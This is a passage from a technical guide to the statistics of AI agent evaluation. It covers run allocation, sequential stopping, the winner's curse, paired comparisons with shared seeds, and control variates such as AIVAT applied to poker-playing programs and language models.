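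Even where one run per task is the most precise choice, some repetition is useful, because an evaluator can't estimate within-task variance from single runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead repeats only a random subset of tasks. In its main design, a model answers each of 880 coding tasks once and 220 of them a second time. If few of the repeated tasks give conflicting results, the evaluator can state a narrower interval for the average over the planned five runs per task. With the same 1,100 answers, this interval was narrower than one from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 31%. The interval covers only those planned runs, not performance on other tasks.

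Giving every task the same number of runs is also not always best. If half the tasks are certain successes or failures and the rest are equally noisy, moving all the runs to the noisy half would halve the variance of the estimated average score for that set of tasks. This is an example of Neyman allocation, which gives each task runs in proportion to its standard deviation when all runs cost the same. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) points out that the evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations and must spend part of the budget estimating them. A few runs can give a misleading estimate, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 45% (one-sided 95% limit). The paper's method therefore gives every task at least one new run after the pilot.

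Similarly, if two agents have different prices but equally noisy outcomes, the number of runs for each should be inversely proportional to the square root of its price. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $99.50 per full run of Android Bench, about a sixteenth of the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it should get four times as many runs. For independent groups, this costs about a quarter less than reaching the same precision with equal numbers of runs.

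### Stopping a comparison early

Stopping early when one agent is far ahead saves runs, but a 5% test has a 5% false-positive rate only if the evaluator checks the results once. An evaluator who checks after each 20% of the planned runs, and stops at the first significant result, will declare a difference between two equal agents about 14% of the time. Five independent tests would give a rate of 23%. The rate here is lower because each later check includes the earlier data. With unlimited checks, a false positive is eventually certain.

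Group-sequential designs fix the number of looks in advance and raise the threshold so that the total false-positive rate stays at 5%. Pocock's method uses the same higher threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a very high threshold and ends near the usual 1.96. The thresholds below, in standard errors of the gap, are for five evenly spaced looks at the two shopkeepers.

| Look | False positives so far, using 1.96 | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
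|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 13% | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 | 2.04 |

These thresholds assume a known standard deviation. With few runs, the evaluator should convert them to p-values and apply those to a t-test.

The single-look plan needed 63 runs per agent to detect a $1,000 gap. O'Brien–Fleming needs at most 65, in five batches of 13, and stops after about 52 on average if the gap is $1,000. Pocock needs up to 80 because its final threshold is harder to pass, but it is more likely than O'Brien–Fleming to stop at the first look, which helps if the gap is much larger than planned.

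A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. It lets the evaluator check the results after every run and stop at any time. One construction, for normally distributed outcomes with a known standard deviation, replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with √((1 + r/n) × ln((1 + n/r) / 0.0025)), where n is the number of runs per agent so far and r is a constant set in advance. If r is 7.4, the multiplier is about 3.0 at 63 runs and 3.2 at 16. The intervals are therefore more than 50% wider than ordinary ones, which is a large loss of precision for an evaluator who could have planned five looks instead.

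How soon a comparison can stop depends on the agents and the question. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public results to see when a subset of tasks settles which agent leads. On the AppWorld benchmark, 15% of the tasks were enough, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, a quarter of the tasks kept wrong decisions within the target but left 56% of comparisons unresolved, and even 95% of the tasks left 27% unresolved. When the question was whether an agent led by a 10-point margin, rather than whether it led at all, 35% of the tasks were enough.

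### Runs that are still pending

Early stopping saves much less when outcomes are slow. Suppose the evaluator opens one real shop for each agent every week, and each shop trades for a year. The first look, after 13 pairs of results, comes at week 64, just as the 65th and last pair of shops opens, so every planned run has already started. Stopping at the third look, in week 90 instead of week 116, saves 26 weeks of waiting but only about 10% of the shop-weeks of trading. If all the shops had opened on the same day, their results would arrive together and no early look would be possible.

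The evaluator must also decide in advance what to do with pending runs. Suppose agent A just passes the threshold of 2.63 at the third look, and the evaluator lets the remaining 26 pairs finish. Their results may make the gap no longer significant, and ignoring them after seeing that they are unfavourable would undo the design's protection. In the plan, the evaluator can either make the decision at the look final or choose to wait for the pending results and specify a test that includes them.

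Runs that finish early are also not typical. A bankrupt shop has a final result within weeks, while a profitable one trades to the end of the year, so an early average over finished runs would consist almost entirely of failures. In programming the bias can go the other way, since an agent may finish quickly when it succeeds and keep trying when it doesn't. Evaluators can avoid this bias by grouping runs by starting date and counting each group, including the shops that closed early, only after its full year has passed.

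Partial runs don't always help. Cheng and colleagues prove that when a yes-or-no outcome is decided only at the last step, precision depends on how many complete runs the budget allows, because an unfinished run gives no information about its own outcome. Forty half-years of trading would then give less information than one full year. When the outcome becomes predictable sooner, an evaluator can stop a run early and use a prediction instead, as a later section explains.

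### The best of many agents

Developers often test many versions of an agent and keep the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, even if each measurement is unbiased. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises because a version is more likely to come first if it was lucky. Among 20 equally good agents with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, compared with 1.16 for five agents and 2.51 for a hundred.

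In the shop example, five runs give a standard error of $894. If all 20 agents truly earn $5,000 on average, the winner will appear to earn about $6,670. A developer who tested each agent against a known standard of $5,000 at the usual threshold would have a 40% chance of declaring at least one better.

The bias is smaller when the agents really differ, but it can still be large. Suppose their true mean profits have a standard deviation of $500. After five runs each, the winner will appear to lead the average agent by about $1,900, while its true lead will be about $460. A developer who trusted the $1,900 estimate would plan a follow-up test with 18 runs per agent. That test would have only a 10% chance of detecting the true lead over an average agent. Reaching 80% power would take about 300 runs per agent.

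Successive halving gives more runs to the agents that have scored best so far. Suppose a developer has 16 agents and 320 runs. The developer gives each agent five runs and drops the lower-scoring half. The remaining eight get ten more runs each, the best four get 20 more, and the last two get 40 more. Each round uses 80 runs, and each finalist ends with 75, whereas an equal division would give every agent 20. The standard error of the difference between the two finalists' averages is about $330, compared with $630 under equal division.

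The method can eliminate the best agent by chance in an early round. If one agent earns on average $1,000 more than each of 15 equal rivals, it has about a one-in-seven chance of finishing in the lower half of the first round. Using more runs in the first round reduces this risk but leaves fewer for the final.

With slow outcomes, successive halving saves runs but takes longer. Four rounds of a year-long test take four years, while running all 16 agents 20 times in parallel takes one. A quicker measure can shorten the early rounds if it ranks the agents in roughly the right order. Hugging Face describes a procedure like this for language models, called Flash-HELM, which gives every model a small test and only the leaders a detailed one. It was based on a finding that a 100th to a 200th of the computation produced nearly the same ranking. On agent benchmarks, using selected tasks has allowed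 reductions of only 2 to 3.5 times (the section on pooling discusses smaller task sets further).

To find out how good the winner is, the developer needs a confirmation sample of new runs from both the winner and the agent it would replace, analysed without the runs that led to the choice. For a $1,000 gap, the planning formula again gives 63 runs per agent. New seeds remove the luck of individual runs, but the winner may also have suited the particular tasks, so a claim about tasks of this kind needs new tasks too. Benchmarks often lack suitable ones. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no held-out tasks and five others had held-out tasks that were too similar to the rest.

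Collecting a confirmation sample takes another full latency period. A developer who can't wait a second year can instead use a stricter test in the first. With 20 candidates, dividing the 5% significance level by 20 raises the threshold to 3.02 standard errors and the number of runs needed per agent from 63 to 120. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%, but the winner's measured lead will still be larger than its true lead on average.

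## Paired comparisons and shared random seeds

The planning formula gives 63 runs per agent partly because random conditions differ between the agents' runs. Agent A may get a year of eager customers while agent B gets a year of late deliveries, and it takes many runs for these differences to average out. In a paired comparison, the evaluator runs both agents under the same conditions and analyses the difference within each pair. If a bad year costs each agent $2,000, the difference between them stays the same.

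### The variance of a difference

For any two outcomes A and B, the variance of A − B is the variance of A, plus the variance of B, minus twice their covariance. Covariance measures how much the outcomes rise and fall together. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Independent runs have a covariance of zero, which leads back to the earlier formula. If the two agents have equal variances, the covariance is the correlation times the variance, and averaging over n pairs gives:

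**variance of the average difference = 2 × variance × (1 − correlation) / n**

The number of pairs needed for 80% power is therefore the old number of runs per agent multiplied by (1 − correlation). For the $1,000 gap between the two shopkeepers:

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed, formula | Pairs needed, exact paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 95 | 97 |
| 0 | 63 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 53 |
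| 0.5 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 |

When the two agents' paired scores have a correlation of 0.9, a test on five pairs of runs detects the gap between the agents 48% of the time, compared with 11% for five independent runs of each agent. At a correlation of 0.2, pairing reduces the number of runs needed by only about a fifth.

Pairing makes the estimate of the spread slightly less precise, because n pairs give only n differences to estimate it from. With five pairs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, compared with 2.31 without pairing, so the paired interval is narrower on average only if the correlation within pairs exceeds about 0.3. With 50 pairs, the loss of precision is negligible.

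If shared randomness affects both agents in the same way, and the rest of their randomness is independent, the correlation between their outcomes equals the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared randomness. How much pairing helps therefore depends on what the evaluator can hold fixed.

| What both agents share | What cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Differences in difficulty | All luck within a task |
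| The environment seed | The simulator's customers, prices and breakdowns | The model's own randomness |
| The model's sampling seed | Random choices of words, until the texts differ | Nearly everything after that point |
| A saved mid-run state | Everything before the save | Luck and decisions after it |

Sharing tasks is the easiest of these. Suppose two agents each succeed in about 60% of runs, with the variances used earlier, 0.144 between tasks and 0.096 within them. If the same tasks are hard for both, their outcomes on a task have a correlation of 0.144 / 0.24 = 0.6. Detecting a 5-point difference with one run per task then takes about 600 shared tasks, compared with about 1,500 per agent if each gets its own. The saving applies only to claims about tasks of this kind in general, because differences in difficulty add no noise to a claim about a fixed list of tasks.

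### Twenty-two shared seeds

The strongest published case for sharing a seed comes from a simulated economy. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, with and without the option of paying everyone a basic income. Both versions used the same 22 seeds. Sharma repeated this for three government objectives and measured the correlation between the paired results across seeds. The correlations were 0.92, 0.99 and 0.95 for output per head, and 0.68, 0.96 and 0.91 for wealth inequality.

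When the government pursued both output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth (0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one household owns everything) by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. This interval is 4.6 times as wide, so an unpaired design would need about 21 times as many runs for the same precision. When the government pursued output alone, even the paired interval for the change in wealth inequality included zero.

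These correlations may not carry over to other settings. A seed in this study fixes the whole training process, including the starting values of the learned policies. Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding basic income adjusts it only locally. Policies trained with the same seed did end up much closer together than policies trained with different seeds, at least in output. An evaluator comparing two finished language models has no shared training history to hold fixed. Sharma also acknowledges that the study covers only one simulator and one kind of intervention.

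Operations researchers call this technique common random numbers, and they have had mixed results with it. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques*, Adewunmi and Aickelin (2013) tested it and two other methods on simulations of a factory, a call centre and a distribution warehouse. Only control variates, the subject of the next section, reduced the variance in all three.

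### One extra draw

Sharing a seed often fails because most simulators take random numbers in order from a single list, and the seed fixes only the list, not what each number is used for. Suppose the list for a simulated shop begins 0.45, 0.20, 0.90. A customer buys if the next number is below the chance of a sale, which is 0.5 at agent A's price and 0.4 at agent B's. After a sale, the simulator uses another number to set the delivery time. The first customer therefore buys at A's price but not at B's, so 0.20 sets a delivery time in A's run and decides whether the second customer buys in B's.

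In A's run, the first customer draws 0.45 and buys. The delivery uses 0.20, and the second customer draws 0.90 and leaves. In B's run, the first customer draws the same 0.45 and leaves. No delivery follows, so the second customer draws 0.20 and buys. The second customer's draw should not depend on B's price, but it changed because B's run skipped the delivery, and every later draw in the two runs is now mismatched.

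*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault in disease simulations. A placebo vaccine should change nothing, but if the program makes an extra random draw to check whether the vaccine worked, everyone's later infections, contacts and recoveries change. Each run is still a valid sample and the average difference over many seeds is still correct, but the runs are no longer paired.

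Attaching each random number to an event instead of to a place in the list fixes this. The program computes the number from the seed and a label such as "purchase, customer 2, day 1", using a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. Customer 2 then draws 0.90 in both runs, whatever happened to customer 1.

In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) matched random numbers across scenarios in Starsim, a disease simulator. Each kind of decision has its own stream of random numbers, the program moves every stream to a known position at each time step, and each simulated person has a fixed slot in each stream. They compared this method with the usual practice of giving both scenarios the same seed and a single list of random numbers for all decisions.

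The reduction in runs was largest when the intervention affected few people. In a simulation of care for mothers after childbirth, where people did not infect one another, the new method needed 38 times fewer runs for the same precision on maternal deaths when 10% of mothers received the care, and 3 times fewer when 90% did. In a simulation of an HIV prevention programme, it needed 24 times fewer runs to estimate infections averted after 5 years, 2.3 times fewer after 20 and 1.4 times fewer after 50. By year 50 the programme had affected most people, directly or through others, so the scenarios with and without the programme had little in common.

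In a simulated shop that runs for a year, keyed draws keep the two runs correlated to the last day if customers act independently of one another. But if early prices change who hears about the shop, what suppliers charge and what is in stock, these effects make the runs diverge, and the correlation falls even though every random number still matches.

Someone also has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Suppose the tenth visitor on day 40 is Maria in A's run and Tom in B's. They share a random draw if the label names the tenth visit, but not if it names the visitor. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a patient who meets a different nurse in each scenario and conclude that the choice is a modelling assumption, which no program can make automatically. Labels must also be specific enough to distinguish repeated events. A label without the date would give Maria the same draw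 every day, so she would always or never be in a buying mood.

### Agents that choose their own words

For language-model agents, part of the randomness comes from the model itself. Two agents could in principle share the random numbers that pick their tokens, but they would draw them in order from a single list, and runs diverge early, as described above. After that, the same number picks words in two different sentences. Keying the draws to events doesn't help, because two different texts have no corresponding words to attach the numbers to. A shared seed also doesn't remove the servers' rounding errors.

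It is more practical to use the same environment seeds for each system being compared and average over the randomness in the model's sampling. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which tests a planning aid for language models, uses one seed to fix the starting state and the noise in what the agent observes, and another to fix the model's sampling. Its full protocol repeats each episode with three sampling seeds, but the reported results use only one.

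Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much of the luck comes from the environment. A small language model used thirteen tools to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. A quarter of the eligible tool calls had a fault, such as an outage or an out-of-date record. Each fault depended on a key made of the tool, the record and the attempt number. The key excluded free text, so the agent couldn't escape an outage by rewording its request.

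In Sakib's experiment, an agent made eight runs of each of 16 tasks under each of eight fault schedules. The schedule accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% afterwards. These shares are also the correlations between two runs of one agent under the same schedule. If two different agents correlated as strongly, sharing the schedule would save between a third and a half of the runs needed to compare them. They would probably correlate less, because one may recover from a fault that makes the other fail. Sakib also chose the mix of faults to make luck matter, so the saving would be smaller in an environment where luck matters less.

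Most of the spread in *Vending-Bench* and *E-Commerce Bench* came from the agents, so the environment's share is probably even smaller there. When planning an evaluation of a language model running a shop, it is therefore safer to assume a correlation of 0.2, which requires 51 pairs, than 0.9, which requires 7.

Sakib mainly asked whether pairing also improves training. The training method rewards each run by comparing it with other runs of the same task, so a good run can look bad if the runs face different faults. Agents trained with shared faults succeeded in 66.8% of final tests, compared with 61.8% for agents trained without them. The gains for the three pairs of training seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 percentage points, which give a 95% interval for the mean gain of about −7 to +17. The experiment also missed its preregistered criterion for success over the whole course of training.

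Giving runs the same random faults can also remove useful information. In more than half of the groups with shared faults, all eight runs received the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. This happened in 13% of the other groups. Pairing can make training noisier even when it makes comparisons less noisy. In a small example that Sakib constructs, it lowers the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model.

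Another reason to pair runs by date is that the provider of a hosted model may change it without announcing the change. If this week's runs of a new agent are compared with last month's runs of an old one, the difference in scores could come from the provider's update. When *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* repeated some of its tests, it reran both the early and later harnesses and compared the new runs, without using the old scores.

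### Continuing from a saved state

If a simulator can save its complete state, an evaluator can run a simulated shop for six months, copy it, and have each of two agents manage one copy for the rest of the year. The copies start with the same stock, cash and customers, so any difference in their results must arise in the second half. The comparison requires only six months of simulation per agent, plus the shared first half.

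*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) uses this method on a survival game with eight levels below the surface and up to 100,000 actions. Coding agents repeatedly rewrote a program that plays the game. Early versions reached the last level in only 0.29% of games, so full games were almost useless for testing code for the later levels. Gallego therefore saved the game whenever the current version reached a new level, then ran both the current and revised versions from that point to the end, starting with the same random numbers. In the one round that relied on this method, the share of fresh games that reached the last level rose from 10.5% to 15.1%. Each round built on the one before, so we can't separate the effect of the saved states from that of another round of revision.

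The result of such a comparison applies to the saved states, which come from the older version's runs. A revised version might never reach them. Gallego therefore rechecked every accepted change from the start of new games and made fresh saves after changes to earlier levels. Many continuations from one save are also a group in the sense used earlier, so forty endings to one half-finished year provide little information about other years.

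A save must include everything that affects what happens next. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) stores the conversation, the states of the agent and its tools, the simulated user's context and the random seed. For agents that operate a computer, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) copies a whole virtual machine, including its memory and disk. *RippleCP* (2026) saves only a coding agent's files and transcript, which takes about 14 megabytes and ten seconds to restore but loses any running programs. An agent that takes over another agent's half-finished run also gets the transcript, including the other agent's notes and plans, and may do worse with these than with its own.

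### Playing the same cards twice

Card players have long used pairing to reduce the effect of luck in the deal. In duplicate bridge, several tables play the same hands, and each partnership is scored against others who held the same cards. An evaluator comparing two poker agents, A and B, can deal a hand and then deal the same cards again with the seats swapped. If A wins $200 with the better cards and B then wins $150 with them, A is $50 ahead over the two deals. With only one of those deals, the evaluator would have seen A either $200 ahead or $150 behind.

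An agent that remembers the deal from the first game knows its opponent's cards in the second, so the evaluator has to erase its memory between games or, with human players, use two separate teams. Some luck still remains, because the players may bluff at random and one early bet can change the rest of the hand. Evaluators can also correct for luck after play, as the next section explains.

### Markets that react

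Two agents that trade in small amounts can face the same recorded prices, so the pairing is exact. An agent that trades in large amounts changes the prices it faces. A simulator can still give both agents the same news and the same arriving traders, but the two price histories diverge once the agents' orders differ. The simulator shouldn't force the prices to match, because the divergence is an effect of the agents' trading. The divergence makes the comparison less precise, as in the HIV simulation, but doesn't bias the average difference between the agents.

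Running both agents in one live market at the same time exposes them to the same news, but it also lets each agent affect the other's results. Suppose the two shops compete for the same customers. A customer who moves from B to A adds one sale to A and takes one from B, which widens the gap by two. The evaluator learns which agent does better when they compete, which may not be the one that would earn more alone.

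Competition also tends to make the correlation negative, since a good year for one shop is a bad year for the other. At a correlation of −0.5, the evaluator needs 95 pairs instead of 63. Shared seeds can also produce a negative correlation without competition. If one trading agent usually bets on rising prices and the other on falling prices, a market that helps one will tend to hurt the other, and independent seeds would give a more precise comparison.

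An evaluator can use the paired runs to check whether sharing seeds helped. Sharing a seed leaves each agent's own variance unchanged, so pairing has helped if the variance of the differences is smaller than the sum of the two agents' variances. This check is crude with few pairs, since a measured correlation of 0.5 from ten pairs is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The evaluator should also commit to the paired analysis in advance, because choosing whichever interval turns out narrower raises the false-positive rate. If the correlation is negative, treating the runs as independent makes the interval too narrow.

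### Twenty-seven revised harnesses

Comparisons can be paired without shared random seeds. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* compares each harness with a later version of itself on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, scored from 0 to 100 for completing levels in few actions. In each of 27 lineages, a model wrote a harness for itself, tried it on five development games and revised it twice. Each pair consists of the first and last versions from one lineage, played on the same 20 held-out games.

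The average gain was 2.80 points, and the 27 gains had a standard deviation of 11.92. The standard error is 11.92 / √27 = 2.29 points. Multiplying the standard error by 2.80, the factor for 80% power, gives a minimum detectable difference of 6.4 points, or 6.7 with the exact t-test. The factor equals the observed gain by coincidence. If the true gain were 2.80 points, a study of this size would detect it about one time in five. The reported interval, −1.44 to 7.35, includes both a slight loss and a useful improvement.

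Without pairing, the study could have detected only very large gains. The final versions scored from near zero to above 90, and the published averages imply a standard deviation of at least 28 points. If the first versions were equally spread out, the correlation within pairs was about 0.9, and two separate groups of 27 lineages could have detected only gains of about 21 points or more. Much of the benefit of pairing comes from comparing each model with itself.

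The remaining noise is mostly real variation in how much a revision helps. When one unchanged harness was tested ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If the other harnesses were equally noisy, unlimited retesting would reduce the minimum detectable difference only from 6.7 to 5.9 points. Testing every version ten times would add about $145,000. Running 126 lineages instead would cost about $85,000 and be enough to detect a gain of 3 points.

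### A handful of fixed seeds

Pairing makes small samples look more persuasive than they are. If two agents are equally good, one of them will still win on all five shared seeds about 6% of the time, so a test that counts only wins needs at least six seeds to reach significance. A t-test can reach significance with fewer seeds, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and a single collapsed shop breaks that assumption.

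Rerunning the same five seeds has the same limit as repeating the same tasks. It shows which agent is better in five particular towns, but not how much the gap between agents varies from town to town.

Developers who test every revision on the same seeds also begin to fit the agent to those seeds. The harness study measured a similar effect with games. Two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five games that the models had used for feedback, and by 2.80 points on the other twenty. The interval for the difference between these gains was 1.78 to 9.77 points. Developers can avoid this effect by giving both agents the same seeds within a comparison and drawing new seeds for the next comparison.

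## Subtracting luck with control variates

Pairing removes luck by giving both agents the same conditions. When an evaluator can't arrange that, they may still be able to correct for luck afterwards if they recorded how lucky each run was. A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the outcome and whose true average the evaluator knows. For example, rain might reduce sales in a simulated shop, and the simulator's programmer knows how many rainy days an average year has. The evaluator can then adjust profit up for an unusually wet year and down for an unusually dry one.

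For an outcome Y and a control variate W:

**adjusted outcome = Y − c × (W − true average of W)**

The bracket averages zero over many runs, so the adjusted outcome has the same true average as Y for any fixed number c. Its variance is:

**variance of Y − 2c × covariance of Y and W + c² × variance of W**

This is a parabola in c. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point, at c = covariance / variance of W. With that coefficient, the variance becomes:

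**variance of Y × (1 − correlation²)**

The number of runs shrinks by the same factor. The 63 runs per agent become 48 if the correlation between Y and W is 0.5, 33 if it is 0.7 and 12 if it is 0.9. The correlation is squared here because its square is the share of the variance in Y that W accounts for. It isn't squared in the pairing formula because the correlation between the two agents' outcomes is already the share of the variance they have in common. If the weather causes half the variance and affects both agents alike, either method halves the number of runs, and using both still only halves it because they remove the same variance.

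### A festival in one year out of five

Suppose the programmer gave the simulated town a 20% chance of holding a music festival each year, and a festival adds $4,000 to the shop's profit. Festivals are then worth $800 in an average year. The evaluator subtracts $3,200 ($4,000 − $800) from the profit of a festival year and adds $800 to the profit of any other year. The average correction is 0.2 × (−3,200) + 0.8 × 800 = 0.

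Five runs of agent A, whose true mean is $6,000, might look like this:

| Run | Festival | Profit | Correction | Adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $8,900 | −$3,200 | $5,700 |
| 2 | No | $5,600 | +$800 | $6,400 |
| 3 | No | $4,300 | +$800 | $5,100 |
| 4 | Yes | $9,800 | −$3,200 | $6,600 |
| 5 | No | $5,900 | +$800 | $6,700 |
| Average | | $6,900 | −$800 | $6,100 |

The agent had one more festival than expected, and the correction removes the effect of that luck. Over many runs, festivals account for 0.2 × 0.8 × 4,000² = 2,560,000 of the total variance of 4,000,000, or 64%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 between festivals and the outcome. The adjustment lowers the standard deviation from $2,000 to $1,200 and the number of runs needed per agent from 63 to 23.

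The evaluator doesn't need to know exactly what a festival is worth. With a guess of $2,000, the corrections are −$1,600 and +$400. They still average zero, and the variance falls by nearly half. Any guess between zero and twice the true effect reduces the variance. A guess of $10,000 would raise it by 80%, but the average over many runs would still be right.

A wrong probability does more damage. If the evaluator believes that festivals come in 30% of years, adjusted averages will be $400 too high in expectation, and more runs won't fix that. The error cancels in a comparison of two agents if both get identical corrections, but not if a festival is worth more to one agent than to the other and the corrections reflect that.

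Evaluators often estimate c from the same runs they are evaluating. If the outcome and the control variate are normally distributed, this multiplies the variance by (n − 2) / (n − 3) for n runs. With 63 runs, the increase is under 2%. With five runs, the factor is 1.5, and a control variate whose correlation with the outcome is below about 0.58 makes the estimate noisier than using none.

### Luck in a hand of poker

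Poker researchers developed this idea furthest, because they had few hands to work with and luck greatly affected the results. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) points out that professionals consider that margin huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

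A poker hand contains several chance events, and the value of each depends on the bets so far. The evaluator therefore uses a value estimate, which predicts the final outcome from the current state of the hand. After each chance event, the evaluator takes the estimated value of what happened and subtracts the average value of everything that could have happened, weighted by probability. The difference is luck, and the evaluator subtracts it from the final result. The players still finish every hand; a later section covers value estimates that replace the rest of a run.

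Suppose two players have each put 100 chips into the pot, one card is still to come, and neither can bet any more. The agent wins if the card is a heart, and 9 of the 44 unseen cards are hearts. Its average result is therefore (9 × 100 − 35 × 100) / 44, a loss of 59 chips. If a heart comes, the agent wins 100 chips, which is 159 better than average, and subtracting that luck gives a corrected result of −59. If no heart comes, it loses 100 chips, which is 41 worse than average, and adding those 41 back also gives −59. The corrected result no longer depends on the last card, but it still reflects the agent's decision to put in the chips.

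Researchers call the whole calculation an advantage sum:

**corrected result = result − sum of (value of what happened − average value of what could have happened)**

The estimate stays unbiased even when the value function is poor. At each chance event, the evaluator measures the gap between the value assigned to the actual outcome and the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. The expected gap is zero whatever the assigned values are and however the players reached that point. A value function that rates all states alike produces no correction, and one that rates good cards as bad adds noise, but neither changes the average over many hands. An agent therefore can't raise its expected score by exploiting errors in the value function.

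MIVAT, which White and Bowling published in 2009, corrects for the cards in this way. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that MIVAT has lowered the standard deviation by up to about 62% in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, which gives the same precision as playing seven times as many hands. In two-player no-limit poker, where players choose their bet sizes, the reduction was only 23%, which cuts the number of hands needed by about 40%.

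### Random choices and unseen cards

Luck comes from the players' choices as well as the cards. Good players make some choices at random so that opponents can't predict them, and a bluff may happen to come at the right moment. AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool", extends the correction to the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. If a program bets with probability 0.3 and checks with probability 0.7 in some situation, its choice is a chance event with known probabilities, so the evaluator can correct for it as for a dealt card.

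AIVAT also uses the cards that the program could have held. The opponent can't see the program's cards, so the opponent would have acted the same way whatever those cards were, provided the program had made the same bets. The evaluator can therefore replace the result for the actual cards with an average over all possible sets of cards, weighted by how likely the program was to hold each set and bet as it did.

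Burch and colleagues tested this on a million hands of two-player no-limit poker, with a program playing against itself.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed, compared with raw results |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT (cards only) | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT and unseen cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

The threefold cut in standard deviation came from a crude value function, built on a simplified game that didn't distinguish between most card situations. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game made for research, the value function was nearly perfect, and AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 3.5 chips to 0.006, also in self-play. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, the value function fitted less well, and the standard deviation fell only from 5.76 to 1.44. When AIVAT also corrected for the opponent's random choices,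 the standard deviation was slightly higher, at 1.78, probably because the value function estimated the worth of those choices poorly.

### Ten thousand hands of Pluribus

Pluribus, a six-player poker program, played 10,000 hands against professionals in a study published in 2019. Its raw result was a loss of 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. The AIVAT estimate was a gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Matching that precision with raw results would have taken about 124,000 hands.

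The two results are consistent, since the raw 95% interval, about −24 to +10, includes the corrected result. The corrected result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is enough for a one-sided test of whether Pluribus won but just short of the 1.96 required for a two-sided test. AIVAT turned an uninformative match into fairly good, though not overwhelming, evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents.

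Most of the gain depended on knowing Pluribus's strategy. Kim and Sandholm didn't have access to it, and when they applied MIVAT to the same hands, the standard error fell only from 8.8 to 8.5.

### Language models at the poker table

A language model's strategy is harder to write down, but the evaluator needs to know only one player's strategy. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model they tested play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker against GTO Wizard AI, a program much stronger than human professionals. They know the program's strategy, so they don't need to know the model's.

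Claude Opus 4.6 won 20.9 big blinds per 100 hands in chips. Averaging over the cards that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces this to 5.6. Luck with the model's own cards and the shared cards accounts for another 7.2, and luck with the program's random choices for 18.8. Subtracting both leaves a loss of 20.4, with a standard error of 4.4. The same adjustments turned GPT-5.4's gain of 29.1 into a loss of 17.8. An evaluator who only counted chips would have concluded that both models beat one of the strongest poker programs in the world.

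Even so, 5,000 corrected hands aren't enough to rank the best models. GPT-5.3 came first with a loss of 16.0 and a standard error of 3.0, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is less than one standard error of the difference. If the true gap is as large as the measured one, confirming it with 80% power would take about 60,000 hands per model. At the prices Provost and colleagues paid, running both models would cost about $16,000 in total.

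*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same opponent to test whether expert rules help language models play. Its software classifies each situation, looks up the relevant advice and gives the model a short list of reasonable actions. The losses below are in big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Loss without PokerSkill | Loss with PokerSkill | Improvement in standard errors |
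|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 (2.5) | 5.7 (2.1) | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 (4.4) | 8.0 (2.9) | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 (2.8) | 8.7 (6.4) | 1.2 |

The first two improvements are significant, but the third is not. The rules alone, with no language model, lost 13.2, as much as GPT-5.5 lost without the rules.

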